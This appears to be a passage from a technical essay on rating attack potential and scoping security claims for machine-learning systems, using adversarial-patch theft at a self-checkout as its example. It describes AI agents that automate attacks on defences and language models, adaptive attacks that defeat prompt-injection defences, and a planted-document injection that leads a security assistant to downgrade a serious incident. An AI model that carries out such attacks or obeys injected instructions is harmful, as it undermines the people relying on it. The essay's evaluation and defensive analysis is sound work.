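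The designer's attack scores 11 points, which is in the Enhanced-Basic band, so the checkout can still meet AVA_VAN.2. The copier's attack scores 1 point, which rules out every AVA_VAN level. The detector is the same in both cases, and the score is lower only because someone has uploaded a file.

### Judgements that change the band

An evaluator could reasonably disagree with several of the designer's points, and small changes have large effects.

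| Judgement | Total | Highest level the checkout can meet |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Rented graphics processors are specialised equipment | 15 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| The rebuilt model counts as sensitive information | 18 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Both of these | 22 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| The visits add up to less than a day of access | 8 | None |

The designer might rent graphics processors to train the surrogate. ISO/IEC (2022) classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, which would add 4 points. However, ENISA's smart-card rules list a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, and let evaluators reconsider whether equipment is bespoke if attackers can rent it. This difference rarely affects the rating, because evaluators use the combination of factors with the lowest total. If a single card at home can do the training in a few days, the total stays at 11, and the extra points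 are justified only if the attack needs many processors at once.

The rebuilt model is harder to score. Suppose only one team at the checkout's developer can read the detector's weights, which makes them sensitive information, worth 7 points. The designer never sees the weights but ends up with a model that makes some of the same mistakes. A score of 0 fits the definitions better, because the designer used only product names that the screen shows to every shopper. The rating already includes the time and access needed to collect those names, so adding 7 points would count the same work twice.

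A score slightly above 0 makes sense if the designer also had to learn something about the detector, such as which public model it came from. For a public design that the developer has altered, ISO/IEC recommends a value between 0 and 3. ENISA has a comparable rule for "sibling products". These resemble the TOE but have fewer protections, so an attacker can practise on them much as on a surrogate. If anyone can buy the sibling but few people know that it can stand in for the real product, evaluators rate it as restricted instead of public.

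The last row of the table depends on how the evaluator measures access. At 20 seconds each, 630 scans take three and a half hours, but the designer needs three weeks of visits to make them. The three and a half hours could count as "easy" access, which ISO/IEC defines as less than a day. Analysts who rate attacks on cars have similar trouble. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that Greiner and colleagues found that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently, and that attack-potential ratings often don't reflect reality. Kamtam and colleagues estimated the window by simulation instead of expert judgement.

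### When one factor replaces another

In attacks on machine learning, the five factors overlap, although adding them up treats them as separate obstacles. The three weeks of visits account for most of the designer's total, because they count towards both elapsed time and the window of opportunity. Queries also gave the designer knowledge that would otherwise have required stealing the weights. Computing power can replace expertise, since trying thousands of random patterns takes more processing but less skill than calculating a good one.

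The rule about the cheapest combination is the best reply to this objection. It makes attack potential a minimum over all the routes *r* that an attacker could take:

P = minimum over r of (time + expertise + knowledge + window + equipment)

The table compares three routes to the same patch. The third assumes that second-hand checkouts are on sale after all.

| Route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
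|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from an insider | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Queries at the till | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Queries on a second-hand checkout | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A second-hand market would therefore reduce the rating from 11 to 6, and the checkout would fail at every level. Taking the minimum across routes accounts for substitution well if the evaluator thinks of every route. If the evaluator misses the lowest-rated route, the rating will be too high and the product will look safer than it is.

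Taking the minimum doesn't prevent double counting within a route. *RMF* avoids double counting by keeping its measures of effort separate, but a laboratory then has no total to compare with a threshold.

### One designer, many thieves

If it takes D hours to design a patch and c hours to use it, and N thieves share the design, the average effort per thief is

D ÷ N + c

With D = 120 and c = 1, a lone thief needs 121 hours. If 1,000 thieves share the patch, they need an average of 1.12 hours each. The designer's rating of 11 applies only to the first thief.

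The smart-card method accounts for this by rating identification and exploitation separately. The designer would score 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 1 for equipment, and the copier would score 3 for time and 2 for equipment. The total is again 11, but the lowest passing total for smart cards is 16, so the checkout would fail. The smart-card table was not written for checkouts, but separate ratings may be useful more widely. GlobalPlatform (2026) applies them to software attacks.

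ENISA describes the first attacker sharing everything with the next as a worst case, because rival criminal organisations may not want to help each other. But if the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, the second has nothing left to do, and ENISA awards no points for exploitation. A patch that works in every branch of a supermarket is almost the same case, except that each thief still has to print it.

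Adding the two phases together can still hide how easy an attack is to repeat. Suppose designing a patch takes more than a month and requires experts from different fields, sensitive information and bespoke equipment. Identification would score 5 + 7 + 4 + 5 = 21. The 5 points for copying the attack would bring the total to 26, which allows AVA_VAN.4 even though anyone with a printer could use the published patch. A shop would learn more from the two separate scores than from the total.

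### An attack that works 3 times in 100

The one-visit shopper's method worked in 3.0% of cases when used on the three fruits that were easiest to imitate. This attack would score about 5 points: 1 for a few days' preparation, 3 for expertise and 1 for a single visit. The checkout fails at every level if the evaluator considers the attack successful; otherwise, the attack doesn't affect the verdict. ISO/IEC leaves "unlikely chance occurrences" out of its basic model, though evaluators may use them to justify a different rating.

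One solution is to convert the success rate into a number of attempts, as ISO/IEC does to work out how long an attacker would take to guess a login number. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the attacker needs 33 attempts on average, or 99 for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At the till, 33 attempts take 11 minutes and add nothing to the score. If each failure destroyed a smart card, the attacker would need 33 cards, which would add 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation.

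The same success rate can therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on what the attacker loses by failing. ENISA similarly says that, for attacks that disturb a running chip, whether one success in 10 or 100 attempts is enough may depend on how people use the product.

Converting a success rate to a number of attempts doesn't always produce a clear verdict. If the checkout locked after three cancelled items, a thief would have about a 9% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.97³), and the laboratory would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Biometric evaluators solve this by setting a maximum error rate in advance. The thief may also need 33 different patches instead of 33 tries with the same one, which would take longer than 11 minutes.

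### Attacks that become cheap later

ISO/IEC proposes filtering research papers by attack potential, but an attack's rating can fall later. Suppose a laboratory had used this filter in 2017 for an online recognition service that allows 1,000 queries a day. At that rate, the Boundary Attack, new that year, would have taken over three months, and that time is worth 13 points. Adding 3 points for expertise would have made the total 16, so a laboratory working at AVA_VAN.2 would have ignored the paper.

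By 2026, an attack that also used only the model's labels needed about 20 queries on average against commercial services. Elapsed time would now score 0, and the total would be 3. Certification based on the 2017 filter would not have tested a service against a method that later became easy.

The filter is still a reasonable way to save time in a single evaluation, but it causes problems when people rely on the result years later. Laboratories could reduce these problems by recording each attack they set aside and which factor excluded it. An attack excluded because it needs many queries or a lot of computing is worth rechecking, since researchers keep reducing both requirements. An attack that requires a secret known to three people is less likely to become easier. Sweden's rule on residual vulnerabilities would not have created such a record in this example, because at AVA_VAN.2 it covers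 only attacks that score 10 to 13.

### Would two laboratories agree?

The Enhanced-Basic band runs from 10 to 13. If two evaluators disagree only about whether equipment is standard or specialised, their totals differ by 4, so they cannot both place the attack in that band. Having several Common Criteria laboratories rate the same attack would help show how often this happens, but no such study appears to have been published.

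The evidence is indirect. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), based on interviews, concluded that Common Criteria "seems to struggle to achieve reliability" among private laboratories. Interviewees described differences between American and European practice. The study warned that unreliable evaluations might lead vendors to look for lenient evaluators.

Better data exists on CVSS scores, which also depend on judging how difficult an attack is. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 196 professional users scored common types of flaw and disagreed on several criteria, including how close the attacker has to get. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. The inconsistencies had more to do with the scoring system than with the users' experience, so using more experienced evaluators might not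 help much.

Official scores for the same flaw can also differ widely. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) includes a flaw that a bug-reporting platform scored at 8.1 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored at 3.5. Some disagreements arise because people rate different things. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw with two attack paths, one hard and one easy. One organisation scored the path that did the most damage, while others may combine the two. Two evaluators could likewise both be right about the checkout patch if one rated the designer and the other rated the copier.

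CVSS users work alone with brief descriptions, whereas Common Criteria evaluators have the product and its design documents, and a certification body reviews their work. The evaluators' ratings may therefore be more consistent. Certification bodies can also supply worked examples, and the interviewees in the 2019 study mentioned annual meetings, training and shared tests. These measures help people settle on a rating, but they don't show how much evaluators' ratings would have differed if they had worked independently.

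*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, uses a study design that Common Criteria laboratories could copy. Eight people from universities and industry scored the separate factors for a set of threats. All eight rated five of the threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten. The researchers calculated the totals and bands themselves, so any disagreement came from the raters' judgements and not from arithmetic. Laboratories could do the same with patches to find out which of the five factors needs a better definition.

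### AI assistance

Elapsed time and expertise are together worth up to 27 points in the general table, more than enough for the highest band. Both depend on how much of the work a person has to do, and AI agents can now do much of it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent received the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to change the pictures within a fixed limit so that the defended model misclassified them. A defence counted as broken if the model's accuracy fell below half its original level. The best agent on real research code broke 11 of 51 defences, or 21%. Another agent broke 18 of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises. The cost was $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model.

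On the research code, the best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and could calculate gradients through 22 of them. Only 13 of those gradients were good enough for a one-step attack, and 11 led to a successful attack with many steps. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents called functions that didn't exist in it. Obsolete code is weak protection, and the agents used models from early 2025, so the 21% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

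Agents have since gone beyond applying known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing attacks on language models, the results of those attacks and a program for testing new ones. They proposed, tested and improved attacks without human help, and their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This matters for the expertise score because ENISA distinguishes experts from proficient attackers partly by their ability to devise new techniques. However, the agents did much worse without the library, and they had full access to the target models.

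Ordinary hacking shows the same trend. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly disclosed software flaws, while one using GPT-3.5 exploited none. Automating such work used to take expertise and days of computation, but according to the survey, teams of agents can now do it after a single instruction in plain language.

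Suppose an AI agent writes the training program and designs the patch for someone with no technical skill. ISO/IEC recognises that freely distributed tools can remove the need for expertise, and the agent is a service that anyone can buy. Expertise would fall from 3 to 0 and the designer's total from 11 to 8, so the checkout would no longer meet AVA_VAN.2. The visits would still take three weeks, because a person would have to take the bottles to the till. As expertise becomes easier to obtain, the rating depends more on access, which the shop can restrict.

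*AutoDojo* (2026) used AI to automate adaptive attacks on ten defences for AI agents that read untrusted text. Five of the defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against four of those five. Some defences still worked, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) proposes a separate score for how easily attackers can use AI. It divides an attack into four steps: finding a target, preparing the attack, delivering it and carrying it out. Each step scores 0 if a suitable AI tool exists, 1 if the attacker would have to train one on existing data, 2 if the attacker could generate the data automatically and 3 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the four.

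The minimum is a poor choice here because an attacker has to complete every step. A chatbot that can list nearby supermarkets would lower the checkout's score to 0, even if no AI tool could design the patch. The highest score would better reflect the hardest step. Mehra and colleagues let analysts use other formulas and say that the method still needs testing.

### How long a rating lasts

A rating describes attackers as they were on a particular date, but the tables and rules change slowly. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 18045:2026* (2026), the European edition of the general method, came out four years after the 2022 edition. The 2025 revision of ENISA's smart-card rules mainly clarified how to classify secret information.

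The life of the product also matters. ENISA suggests that if evaluators need a general limit beyond which an attack on a smart card is too slow to be practical, three to five years is a sensible worst case, because issuers normally replace cards in about that time. ISO/IEC gives the example of a key that changes every week, which leaves no time for an attack that takes two weeks. Retraining a checkout detector every week does not necessarily have the same effect, because a patch designed for last week's detector may still work on this week's, whereas last week's key will not.

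Updates can even help attackers. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), the abstract of a talk by two officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a security fix, and can find vulnerabilities within minutes that would help them attack others. When a vendor fixes a certified product, its rating may therefore become outdated sooner for customers who haven't installed the update.

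The Common Criteria community discussed these problems at its conference (ICCC) in Rome in autumn 2026. The description of one panel, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things that AI is reshaping, and mentions the risk that evaluators who rely on AI will lose their own skills. In *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), Malacario argued for adapting certification instead of replacing it. The agenda (ICCC, 2026) also listed talks on monitoring products after certification in Canada and on moving from "certify before patching" to managing risk throughout a product's life. None of the published abstracts for the AI sessions proposes an expiry date for ratings.

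A developer could give buyers some idea of a rating's durability by publishing its margin, the number of points between the easiest known attack and the lowest passing total. The designer's attack has a margin of 11 − 10 = 1 at AVA_VAN.2. A one-step fall in time, expertise or window of opportunity would make the checkout fail. The office lock described earlier has a margin of 18 − 14 = 4 at AVA_VAN.3, and would still pass after a one-step fall in any single factor.

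## Whether labels and ratings fix the scope of a claim

Suppose the checkout's developer combines both methods and advertises that the product "resists black-box evasion attacks of Basic attack potential". A buyer who treats this as a full description of what the checkout withstands is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The label "black-box" picks out a definite set of attackers.
2. Attack potential ranks their attacks by difficulty, so a threshold separates the attacks that the checkout must resist from the rest.
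3. An evaluator can find every attack below the threshold.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the claim has a definite scope.

### Do the premises hold?

The label "black-box" doesn't specify a definite set of attackers. It fits both a shopper who makes one visit and a customer who scans goods for weeks, and Suya and colleagues distinguished 24 kinds of black-box attacker. "White-box" is more definite because knowing everything is a clear upper limit, although official definitions disagree about whether "everything" includes the training data. A developer can fix this by replacing the label with a list of what the attacker knows.

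Attack potential ranks attacks at least roughly, but a threshold requires precise scores near the cutoff. Few evaluators would dispute that printing a published patch is easier than extracting a key from a chip. At AVA_VAN.2, however, the checkout must resist attacks that score below 10, and the designer's patch scored anywhere from 8 to 22 depending on the evaluator's judgement. Two laboratories that agree on every fact about the patch could therefore disagree about whether the claim covers it.

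The ranking also changes over time. As attacks become easier, more of them fall below the threshold, so a claim about "Basic attack potential" covers more attacks each year even though its wording stays the same.

The third premise, that the evaluator can find every attack, has the weakest support. Even inventors who tested their own defences against adaptive attacks missed the ones that Tramèr and colleagues found. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) helps explain why. Engineers of critical systems combine testing with a thorough understanding of how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning. An evaluator who reads a door lock's program may notice that its counter for wrong guesses resets too early, but reading a detector's 20 million weights would not reveal which pattern of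 colours makes it mistake wine for milk.

However, the argument doesn't need this premise. The claim "No attack that scores below 10 works" covers the same attacks whether the evaluator searches for a day or a year, although a better search gives a buyer more reason to believe it.

Even a perfect label and a perfect rating would not fix the scope of a claim, because neither includes the attacker's goal. In the mock shop, the one-visit method was far better at hiding products from the detector than at making it misname them, although the attacker's knowledge and nearly all of the work were the same. Whether the detector "resists" this attacker therefore depends on the goal.

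### The general form of a claim

A claim with a definite scope has this form:

for every attack *a* in A, Pr(*a* succeeds | C) ≤ p

A is the set of attacks that the claim covers, C is the set of conditions, and p is the highest chance of success that the developer accepts. The limit p applies to each attack separately, not to their average, as with species of fake finger.

An "attack" here has to mean a method of making a patch, not one particular patch. Some printable pattern almost certainly fools the detector, and a shopper could print it by luck, so if every printable pattern counted as an attack, the claim would fail for almost any detector. Similarly, the method "pick one of the 5,026 allowed login numbers at random" has a 1 in 5,026 chance of working, even though typing 4071 always works if that is someone's number.

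The method may use only information that the claim allows the attacker to have. Once someone posts a working patch online, anyone can use the method of printing it, so the claim has to specify whether attackers may use published patches.

The value of p determines how much testing the developer needs. If a method fails in all of *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its chance of success is at most p when

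(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 5%, this takes 59 trials, and for p = 1% it takes 299. Bloomfield and Rushby give "no more than once in a million demands" as an example of a bound that assurance is meant to justify. A tester would need about three million trials to support that bound by testing alone, or almost two years of continuous scanning at 20 seconds per item. Those trials would cover only one method of attack, so the tester would have to repeat them for every other method.

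### Which fields the label and the rating fill

To specify A, C and what counts as success, a developer has to fill in nine fields.

| Field | White-, gray- or black-box label | Attack-potential rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and success criterion | No | No |
| Items of knowledge | Only at the extremes | Partly: scores how closely the developer guards them |
| Query budget and feedback | No | Partly: queries add to time and access |
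| What the attacker can change | No | No |
| Effort limit | No | Yes, for a given table and date |
| Number of tries | No | Only if tries take time or use up samples |
| Whether the attacker adapts to the defence | Only if "white-box" includes the defence | Partly: secret details of the defence count as knowledge |
| System boundary and operating conditions | No | No |
| Period of validity | No | No |

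The rating fully determines only the effort limit, and the label does not reliably determine any field. Neither covers the goal, the permitted changes, the boundary or the period.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) shows how specific the goal has to be, using the example of an AI assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident without anyone having broken into a computer. A tester could not tell whether the attack had succeeded if the goal were only "The system should be safe", but could if the rule were that the assistant must never downgrade a serious incident without a human analyst's confirmation.

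Allahbakhsh and colleagues also separate attacks from ordinary errors. A wrong answer counts as an attack only if an attacker with the stated capabilities caused it and it defeated the system's purpose. If the checkout detector misreads a bottle in dim light, that is an ordinary error. The case is less clear if a thief looks for bottles that the detector misreads, so whoever makes the claim should state whether the attacker may choose the bottle.

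The boundary can change the result even when the detector stays the same. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that failures of complex systems often come from drawing the boundary too narrowly. They recommend surrounding machine learning with simpler safeguards and relying on the model as little as possible. Suppose a patch works on the detector in 5.8% of attempts and the developer adds a scale that catches nine out of ten substitutions. If the two checks fail independently, the thief's chance falls to 0.58%. But a thief who knows about the scale will choose a cheap product that weighs as much as the wine, and the scale will then catch far fewer substitutions. If a claim includes the scale, the developer therefore has to specify whether the attacker knows about it.

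### The case for leaving scope to the security target

Common Criteria evaluators could object that the security target and its assumptions state the scope of a claim, and that a rating is meant only to set the evaluator's effort by determining how strong an attack the laboratory has to consider. EU law also distinguishes methods from requirements. In the regulation behind the EUCC scheme, published by EUR-Lex (2025), a "state-of-the-art document" specifies either evaluation methods, techniques and tools or the security requirements for a type of product. A rating table falls under evaluation methods.

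This objection is largely right about Common Criteria. A security target has a place for most of the nine fields, so a developer who filled it in carefully could give the claim a fairly definite scope.

A developer can write "an attacker with Basic attack potential" without specifying queries or permitted changes. Outside biometrics, the general method doesn't require the developer to state a maximum chance of success. Many claims about machine learning appear in research papers or brochures, without a security target.

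A protection profile could require every developer of a product type to fill in the same fields. A profile for machine learning in general, like the one on the ICCC programme, could list the fields but not set their values, because a query budget that suits a checkout would not suit a malware filter. A separate module for checkouts could set the values, which would also let buyers compare products. ISO/IEC 26160, the planned guidance on evaluating the rest of an AI product, could supply standard wording for some of the fields.

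A claim can have a definite scope that is still badly chosen. For example, a developer who knows that the best attack needs 520 queries could set the query budget at 500. Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist that an attack be feasible for the attacker described, so a tester can't overwrite the weights and call it an outsider's attack. Buyers need to check for the opposite problem, a claim that allows the attacker less than the real shop does. If customers can scan as often as they like, a thief can exceed the 500 queries allowed in the test.

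### What prEN 18282 requires about the attacker

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists types of attack, including poisoning and evasion, but sets no limits on the attacker's knowledge, queries or effort. The protection only has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

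Even "unauthorised" is open to interpretation. The shop invites customers to scan goods, and the developer pays the contractor's worker to label pictures. The customers and the worker all have permission to use the system in some way, but not to cheat it.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 to support this article. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An automated checkout is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but developers can also apply the standard to systems that are not high-risk.

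CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, includes a section called "Attacker knowledge assumptions" in its requirements for adversarial testing. Other sections cover operating circumstances, the events that trigger new tests, acceptance criteria and threat documentation. These sections correspond to several of the nine fields. Query budgets, effort limits and the number of tries have no headings of their own, so they would have to come under broader headings such as test design.

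If developers only have to write "black-box" in the section on attacker knowledge, the claim will still fit both shoppers. A list of what the attacker knows would remove much of the ambiguity.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example could also be hard to apply to the checkout, because it requires a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" but doesn't say how to measure size. A sticker that covers 0.38% of the picture is small by area, but it may change the pixels beneath it from black to white. The definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A developer should therefore describe the permitted changes directly instead of relying on the term "adversarial example".

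CEN-CENELEC says the standard will not guarantee protection against every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may use another measure if they justify it in their documentation. Both provisions are sensible, but they make it more important for developers to state which attacks they considered. The wording may still change. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 15 July, and the final standard is due in January 2027.

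### Claims about language-model safeguards

Developers of large language models face a similar problem with misuse safeguards, the measures that stop users, who are the attackers here, from getting harmful information or actions from a model. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence.

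Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, developed such a claim for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their attacker is a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

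The developer pays a team of testers to try to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each tester gets the model to fulfil over time. Assessors grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). This produces a curve relating time to success instead of a single verdict. A laboratory could do the same for the checkout and might report that a skilled designer could pass off 2% of wines as something cheaper after 20 hours of work and 10% after 60 hours. A shop could compare such a curve with its own acceptable limit, which it can't do with a score of 11 points.

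Clymer and colleagues also convert account bans into time. The developer doesn't ban testers during the main evaluation, but adds the hours a novice would need to get around each ban. Safeguards outside the model therefore count toward the same measure of effort.

The argument assumes that testers are more competent on average than individual novices, with competitive resources and good incentives, so novices should take at least as long to get past the safeguards. Because it doesn't require testers to find every attack, it is easier to defend than an argument that does. But many novices can search at once, and the luckiest may be faster than the average tester. If 10,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding within the tested time, about 10 will succeed. The result also depends heavily on the testers, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed.

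The final claim is about expected harm. To calculate it, the developer estimates how long people would keep trying. Suppose 1,000 dishonest shoppers use the supermarket's branches, and 5% of them would spend 10 hours on a patch but only 1% would spend 40. A defence that raises the necessary work from 10 hours to 40 reduces the number of shoppers willing to do it from 50 to 10. If one of those 10 shares a patch, the other 990 can use it without doing the work themselves.

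Clymer and colleagues handle such changes by limiting the claim to a short period. The developer keeps testing after release and forecasts the risk one month ahead. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer has that month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need. A company that runs its model online can make such corrections centrally, but a checkout maker may have to update machines in hundreds of shops.

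### The checkout claim with every field filled

The developer originally claimed that the checkout "resists black-box evasion attacks". A complete version might read, "For every method of attack within the limits below, the chance of success during one visit is at most 5%."

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Goal and success criterion | The thief wants to pay for a wine that costs more than €10 as any product under €3. The attack succeeds if the cheaper product appears on the final bill. Hiding a product from the detector is not covered. |
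| Knowledge | The thief knows the detector's family and has any patches and programs published before the test. The thief does not have the weights, the training pictures or the decision threshold. |
| Query budget and feedback | 500 scans of unaltered goods, over all visits and accomplices. The thief sees only the name and price, and can choose each item after seeing the last answer. |
| What the thief can change | One printed sticker of up to 5 × 5 cm on the bottle. The thief can choose the bottle, its angle and the position of the sticker, but may not use another container or touch the camera. |
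| Effort limit | One month's work by one proficient person with a home computer and any AI tools on public sale at the time of the test. |
| Number of tries | Three per visit. Every scan of a bottle with a sticker counts as a try. After three cancelled items, the machine locks and an attendant inspects the goods. |
| Adaptation | The thief knows how every defence in the checkout works and designs the sticker to get past it. |
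| Boundary and conditions | The claim covers the camera, the detector and the lock, under the shop's normal lighting. There is no scale. The thief cannot reach the server or obtain a checkout to practise on. |
| Period | Twelve months from the test. The developer repeats the most successful attacks after each retraining and withdraws the claim if any of them exceeds 5%. |

The mock shop results suggest roughly whether the snack detector could meet this claim. With the one-visit method, the attacker's chosen product appeared in up to 0.5% of cases. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, which is within the limit. The regular customer's method worked in up to 5.8% of cases, which gives 1 − 0.942³, or about 16%, so the claim would be false. The real figures could be higher because the thief here can use any cheap product. They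 could also be lower because printed patches tend to work less often than digital ones.

The developer could respond by improving the detector, adding a scale, reducing the query budget or raising the limit from 5% to 20%. Buyers would see any of these changes in the claim, whereas the wording "resists black-box evasion attacks" could stay the same whichever change the developer made.

A shop can also work out what the claim leaves open. The 5% applies to one visit, so a thief who comes back ten times could have up to a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The claim also excludes other containers, so it doesn't cover a shopper who hides the bottle in an empty milk carton.
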